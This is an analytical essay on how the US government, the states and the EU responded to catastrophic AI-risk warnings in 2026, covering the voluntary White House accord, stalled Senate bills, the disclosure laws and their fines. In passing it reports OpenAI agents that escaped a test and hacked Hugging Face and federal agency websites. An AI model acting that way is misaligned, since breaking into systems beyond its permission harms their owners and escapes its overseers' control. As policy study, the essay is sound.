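Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up shares in the company. He wrote on 8 September that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action.

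OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used Kingdon's term in a blog post: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Two days later, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

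Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). AI leaders who call for regulation may sincerely fear the technology, or they may expect the rules to be milder than Trump suggests, or to hurt their competitors more.

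On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to fast-track a bill that would require advanced AI models to have an emergency off switch. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that such a broad rule might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The House was due to leave at the end of that week and not return until after the November election.

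The bipartisan Senate bill then stalled too. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that its negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, expected no committee action before the election. The talks had had momentum 19 days earlier.

### The White House accord

Later on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control they promised:

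1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

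The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor, so each company will hire the auditor that judges it.

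That same day, Cruz blocked a compulsory alternative in the Senate. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating a safety board that could set enforceable standards. Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said federal standards must also deal with the growing number of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

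The full Senate never voted on Warner's bill or Kennedy's. A single objection can block a request for unanimous consent, so the two failures don't show that most senators were opposed. Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead the AI caucus in Congress, thought several bills had enough support to pass, though no vote has tested this, and he called the problem "a leadership issue".

### The task force and the December deadlines

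On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing published at the time of the announcement gave the task force a role in enforcing the AI Responsibility Accord.

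It has since helped set some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

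The deadlines make the promises easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). So a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it knows whether its controls work.

### Proposed, promised and binding

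| Federal measure | Date in 2026 | Binding on companies? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access to new models before release | 2 June | No | Ordered as a voluntary scheme |
| Kennedy's off-switch bill | 16 September | Yes, if passed | Blocked in the Senate |
| Warner's safety board bill | 29 September | Yes, if passed | Blocked in the Senate |
| White House accord | 29 September | No | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December |
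| Task force report | 4 October | No | Due in early February 2027 |

The federal measures that went ahead are all voluntary for companies, and the compulsory ones failed. Some states have passed binding laws on advanced AI, which give companies new legal duties.

### What did the warnings change?

Mythos had the clearest effect, on the June order. The administration had opposed such measures, but it issued the order less than two months after the Mythos announcement, and the order dealt mainly with the danger Mythos had revealed. Officials could also check whether the software flaws existed, while nobody could check Coxon's forecast of extinction in the same way.

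It is harder to tell what produced the accord, because so much happened in September, but its wording suggests that the hacking incidents mattered a great deal. The companies promised to keep their models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's agents had done this at Hugging Face and, as OpenAI disclosed just before the signing, on the websites of three federal agencies.

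Many politicians who wanted action preferred to talk about dangers smaller than extinction. In an interview carried by The Straits Times (*'I'm not a doomer'*), Warner called talk of extinction "over the top" but warned that swarms of AI agents might take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. A senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Politicians seem to have used the attention Coxon's warning attracted to argue for protection against cyberattacks, whose victims are easier to picture.

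Few of the ideas were new. The two House bills dated from July, and the Senate bill was a revived proposal. Coxon's warning gave the proposals publicity, as Kingdon's theory would predict, but it didn't make the politics favourable. Trump opposed new rules, and House leaders were in no hurry.

The approaching election could explain both the activity and the lack of a law. It gave politicians a reason to show concern, but it meant the House had only four days of business left when Coxon's warning spread. Many Democrats preferred to act in 2027, when they hoped to control Congress. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that the companies were preparing for a Democratic Congress, which gave them their own reason to sign something mild in September.

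The companies also called for rules partly for reasons unrelated to the warnings. The day after Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's Sam Altman promoted a plan in Congress that included compulsory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. That was before the Hugging Face disclosure and three months before Coxon's post. The industry wanted Congress to deal with the differing state laws, and would have wanted this even if no agent had hacked anyone.

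Industry support can make a warning less persuasive. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with non-profits that campaign on AI risk. Coxon replied that the decision to leave was his own. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

These explanations could all be true, and a single sequence of events can't show how much each contributed. The incidents and warnings probably made the accord happen sooner and influenced its contents. There is much less reason to think they brought the United States close to a federal law, at least before the election.

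### A first step or a substitute?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord a "significant positive step" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Amodei, who had asked for much more, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The best argument for the accord is that the companies could begin at once, while Congress could not pass anything for weeks. If Congress later requires audits, the companies will already have auditors, internal teams and board committees. Crowell & Moring note that a bill already before the House includes many of the same principles. The accord might also matter in negligence cases, as other voluntary standards can.

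Critics think the accord gave politicians a reason not to regulate. Basu writes that it "formalizes industry self-regulation" as the government's response to the incidents. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles and promised only that Congress would deliberate further. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies about to sell shares to the public for the first time would put safety ahead of profit.

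The evidence on self-policing from that week is mixed. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, in The New Indian Express, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model on 28 September because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. The next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A company can also overrule an auditor, as it can its safety staff, if the auditor's findings have no legal force.

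Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and three years later Congress had not turned them into law. Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, so this doesn't prove that the commitments prevented a law.

The accord did not stop a law that was about to pass, so the critics are wrong if that is what they mean by "replaced regulation". The Senate talks had already stalled, the House was away and the president was opposed. The accord could still make a law less likely later, because opponents can now argue that the companies are already doing what it would require. Even so, several new federal bills were under discussion in early December. But the accord sets no date for turning its promises into law and says only that this may make sense "over time".

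### Warnings are not catastrophes

None of the AI incidents described here came close to the $100 billion in losses or one million deaths that experts have used to define a catastrophe. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence of how the American government responds to warnings and limited damage, and its response to a catastrophe could be very different.

Past disasters suggest that the government response to an actual AI disaster would be much larger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American spending on counterterrorism at home and abroad rose from $16 billion that year to $260 billion in 2008. Presidents and opposition lawmakers acted together quickly during the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said of Congress. Schatz wanted the Senate to return to Washington before the election if AI caused a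 "catastrophic event", and otherwise to take up the issue afterwards.

A larger response would not necessarily be better. In 2008 and 2020, the government was mainly trying to limit harm already happening, not to prevent the next disaster. After an AI catastrophe, rebuilding could also take the money and attention that prevention needs, as in the model by Galanis and colleagues. Human extinction would leave nobody to respond, so only a smaller disaster or a convincing warning could prompt a government to prevent it.

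Warner had a similar objection to the Cruz and Klobuchar bill, much of which dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident," he said. Several had already happened by then, and Congress had not passed a law in response.

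## What have legislators written into law about catastrophic AI risk?

By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, but Congress had not. To write these laws, legislators had to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe, which companies to cover and how to punish violations.

### California's two attempts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

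Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, since a small specialised model might do just as much harm, and that the bill took no account of whether anyone used a model in risky settings. He argued that a law aimed at the wrong models could give the public a false sense of security, but also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

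A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Size still determines which developers it covers, so the size test can't have been the only problem with SB 1047. Newsom may have accepted the test the second time because a badly chosen threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires documents than in one that can keep a product off the market.

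### Three similar state laws

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish a report on what it can do and how they intend people to use it. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue also has to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one and how it protects the model from theft.

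New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that made it much more like California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which imposes most of the same duties and also requires an audit by an independent third party.

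The fines and deadlines for the three laws in the table come from *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF.

| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Compulsory outside audit | Largest fine | Ban on releasing dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | 72 hours | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | Yes |
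| SB 53, California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | No | $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | 72 hours | Yes | $3 million for repeat violations | No |

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Illinois is a partial exception. Legislators in California and New York included mandatory audits in earlier versions of their bills but later removed them.

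### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

All three laws define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behavior by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

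The threshold's death toll and dollar amount are roughly equivalent, since 50 deaths at $10 million each come to $500 million. Both are far lower than the million deaths or $100 billion in the Delphi study. The median expert's answer in the LEAP survey suggests that AI will probably cause enough harm to cross the threshold by 2050.

A low threshold is useful because a precaution that prevents an accident with 60 deaths may also prevent a much larger one. But a developer has the same duties and faces the same maximum fine whether the danger is 51 deaths or human extinction, and the definition does not require it to spend more effort on the larger loss.

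The wording could also exclude some important risks. A company might argue that a 0.1% chance of disaster isn't "material", even if the disaster would cost $1 trillion. Because the harm has to come from one incident, a model that helped thousands of criminals steal a total of $5 billion in separate thefts might not count.

### Europe, Britain and China

The EU AI Act is built around "systemic risk", which it does not define by a set number of deaths or dollars in damage. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also add smaller models to the list, which partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

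A code of practice sets out how companies can show they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign. The European rules also cover harms that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation of the public and violations of people's rights. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

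The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act as passed let the Commission impose fines from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and can't stop a release. China has planned a comprehensive AI law but not passed one, and its existing rules mostly concern services offered to the public. Since 2023, companies have had to submit chatbots that could influence public opinion to a security assessment, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The government designed these powers mainly to control content rather than to prevent mass deaths.

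### A model the American government did stop

Even without a federal law on catastrophic AI risk, the Trump administration used export controls to take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 it forbade Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which was built on the same technology as Mythos. In practice this closed the model to everyone, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

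Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, objects that officials had to improvise with powers that nobody had designed for AI and that the company got no hearing, but takes no side on whether the decision was wise. The episode is a good argument for a federal law even for people who doubt that AI is dangerous, because without one the government apparently will not leave developers alone.

Since then, members of Congress have proposed several ways to stop a model. The most direct is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

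The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and one of the models was unreleased. Legislators who respond quickly to an incident can easily base a bill's scope on the wrong feature of it.

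In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and only if a judge agreed. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but getting it could take longer than a fast-moving cyberattack allows.

### Three federal bills

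*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three larger bills that were under discussion in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
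| Who evaluates models | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Approval from the government | Model meets federal safety standards |

MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough, whereas with a power to block releases, the government would have to notice the danger first. Licensing would also delay every safe model, which is what critics of early regulation worry about most.

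Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's network. That would bring developers closer to the strict liability Weil recommends, but it would not help when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight. This could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

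Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main duties would start in September 2028. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would grow more than twentyfold in that time if it kept doubling every four months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until then the government would have to recognise an emergency without most of the testing that the law is supposed to provide.

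More is public about FRONTIER, because Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a version in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three groups of developers:

- Any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
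- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed organisation to judge continually whether its precautions are adequate.

If that organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, which would rule out another improvised order.

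The bill's emergency power depends on a danger being "imminent", and few officials would use that word for a trillion-dollar disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening in the next year. The power is suited to a danger someone has already found. For an ordinary tail risk, the important part of the bill is the judgement about whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

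The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an unusually explicit test for precautions. They are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This is close to a legal requirement to calculate expected damage.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected damage is $10 billion, so it passes. A further precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, but the developer could skip it and still pass. A better test would be whether any further precaution is worth its cost, the approach Jones uses to work out the best safety budget.

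The test also requires an estimate of the probability of disaster. If the evaluator puts it at 3% instead of 1%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the same model fails, so the result could depend on which organisation the developer hires.

The bill tries to discourage developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. An evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its licence if models it had checked were found to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy. But licensed evaluators would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Losing a licence may matter more to an evaluator than a lawsuit, but only if the regulator is willing to revoke licences.

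Another weakness of the July text is that the regulator could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers find ways to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them. Newsom's point about small models would then be stronger than it was in 2024.

### Preemption

For most of 2025 and 2026, it seemed that a federal law could pass only if it preempted, or overrode, state laws on the same subject. Developers wanted a single set of rules, and many Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all.

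In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have preempted state laws without offering much in return. After that vote, the administration turned to other means. Its December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

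Pressure on individual states could work without a new federal law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, is a Republican, so the division over preemption doesn't simply follow party lines.

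The first serious bargain came on 4 June, when Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered federal audits, incident reporting and $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it preempted so much state law that it was worse than nothing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the preemption would have covered, for example, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

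The proposed federal limits on state AI laws then narrowed twice. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers only in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal "floor" that would leave more protective state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills would now override stronger state laws.

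Trahan's floor would still preempt weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It may be hard to tell which law is weaker. If the federal law required audits and gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's law, which gives them 72 hours but requires no audits, would be stricter on reporting and more lenient on audits. A court would have to compare the laws duty by duty or decide which duty matters more.

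The industry argues for one set of rules because different requirements cost money, especially for small firms. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. More than 90% of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which there were 131 in 2025 alone. It is weak evidence about the laws on catastrophic risk, which are nearly identical and apply only to a handful of very large companies.

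Trahan could drop preemption from FRONTIER partly because the election changed the makeup of Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But they will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to override him. Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER by the start of December. Dropping preemption makes the bill better for Democrats, but it also removes the main thing Republicans were getting.

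### Fines and expected damage

A developer that runs a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm creates $10 million in expected damage, so deterring it would take about that much in fines. The table shows what it would take for the fines in each law or bill to add up to $10 million.

| Law or bill | Largest fine | To reach $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | Ten violations |
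| RAISE Act and SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | Four violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | One violation |
| FRONTIER, ordinary duties (July) | $1 million per violation per day | Ten days |
| FRONTIER, emergency order (July) | $10 million per violation per day | One day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | $20 million per day | One day |

The state fines are tiny relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $1 million about every six minutes. The European fine increases with revenue and could reach $1.35 billion for a company with $45 billion in revenue.

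Lawyers disagree about how firmly the states' limits apply. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the state laws as capping a company's total liability for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million. FPF notes that a state might be able to punish several violations on the same day. Even so, a prosecutor would need to find 10,000 violations, each drawing California's largest fine, to match the expected damage from a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

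The more important problem is that the state laws fine a company only for failing to publish a framework, breaking its own framework, making false statements or failing to report an incident. A developer that met these requirements would owe no fine even if its model killed a thousand people. Victims could still sue under ordinary tort law, but causation can be hard to prove and the developer may have too few assets to pay the damages.

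The vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed its largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, rather than for missing documents. These fines rose with the cost of training. The maximum for a first violation was $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power, which equals the expected damage in the example, and $100 million for a $1 billion model. Even the larger fine would have fallen far short of covering a real catastrophe.

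A fine can deter a company from hiding information even if it is smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, as long as it would cost the company more, on average, than hiding the information would save. If writing a report costs $200,000 in staff time, a $1 million fine is enough to make most companies write one. But if disclosing an embarrassing incident would cost a company $20 million in sales, and it has a 50% chance of getting away with silence, the fine would have to be more than $40 million to make disclosure cheaper. The state laws are therefore likely to work well for routine reports and least well for the incidents the public most needs to know about, unless employees come forward.

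FRONTIER's emergency fine may also be too small to deter a large company. A company with $45 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $123 million a day. If half of that came from a suspended model, paying the fine of $10 million a day could be cheaper than obeying the suspension. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations would probably do more to make executives comply.

### Does disclosure reduce the risk?

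Supporters of disclosure see it as a sensible response when nobody knows how large a risk is or what would reduce it. A legislator who requires a safety framework doesn't have to choose a probability or a technical method. The developer knows more about its models and can change the framework as it learns, while a fixed standard could be out of date within months. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Rep. Lori Trahan's office published the remark in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for FRONTIER, a bill that would adopt the policy he prefers. His argument still has merit, and Casper and colleagues also make it for process rules.

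The case against relying on disclosure is that publishing a risk does not remove it. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies argued that transparency would keep falling short unless the federal government set binding standards, and they called for compulsory audits. Disclosure also leaves developers under the same competitive pressure, which Schiff gave as one reason for rejecting voluntary safeguards in October, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. For example, if a developer truthfully reports that it has cut its testing from three months to one, its rivals may mainly learn that they can do the same.

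Both sides could be right, because disclosure reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it. If reports reveal half of all serious dangers in time and someone fixes half of those, the risk falls by a quarter, so a 1% chance of disaster becomes 0.75%. For a $1 trillion disaster, that lowers the expected damage by $2.5 billion, far more than the reports would cost. But if nobody has the power or the incentive to fix anything, the risk does not fall. Customers, insurers and courts may supply some of that incentive, and the state laws leave the rest to the developer. The federal bills would let the government block a model, which would give it a way to act on what it reads.

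There is little evidence on compliance, since even California's law, SB 53, has been in force only since January 2026. Bullock's main example is xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity. The company complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that described its precautions briefly and in general terms, while its competitors typically publish much more. California has no realistic way to make xAI add detail.

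This shows that a company can satisfy the law without telling the public much. It doesn't show that xAI is less careful than its competitors, who may just write better documents. SB 53 may encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a framework with few specific promises is hard to break. A regulator that could set minimum standards for these documents would reduce the problem. Bullock thinks the Commerce Department could do this far better than a state, although New York has given its financial regulator some power to write rules.

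Audits can check whether a company's practice matches its paperwork, but the Illinois law creates an incentive problem by having the developer choose and pay the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete over who will cause their clients the least trouble, since the law requires only that they be competent and follow accepted practice, and Illinois has no explicit power to write more detailed rules. Accepted practice barely exists in such a new field, so the first auditors will largely define the standard by which others judge them.
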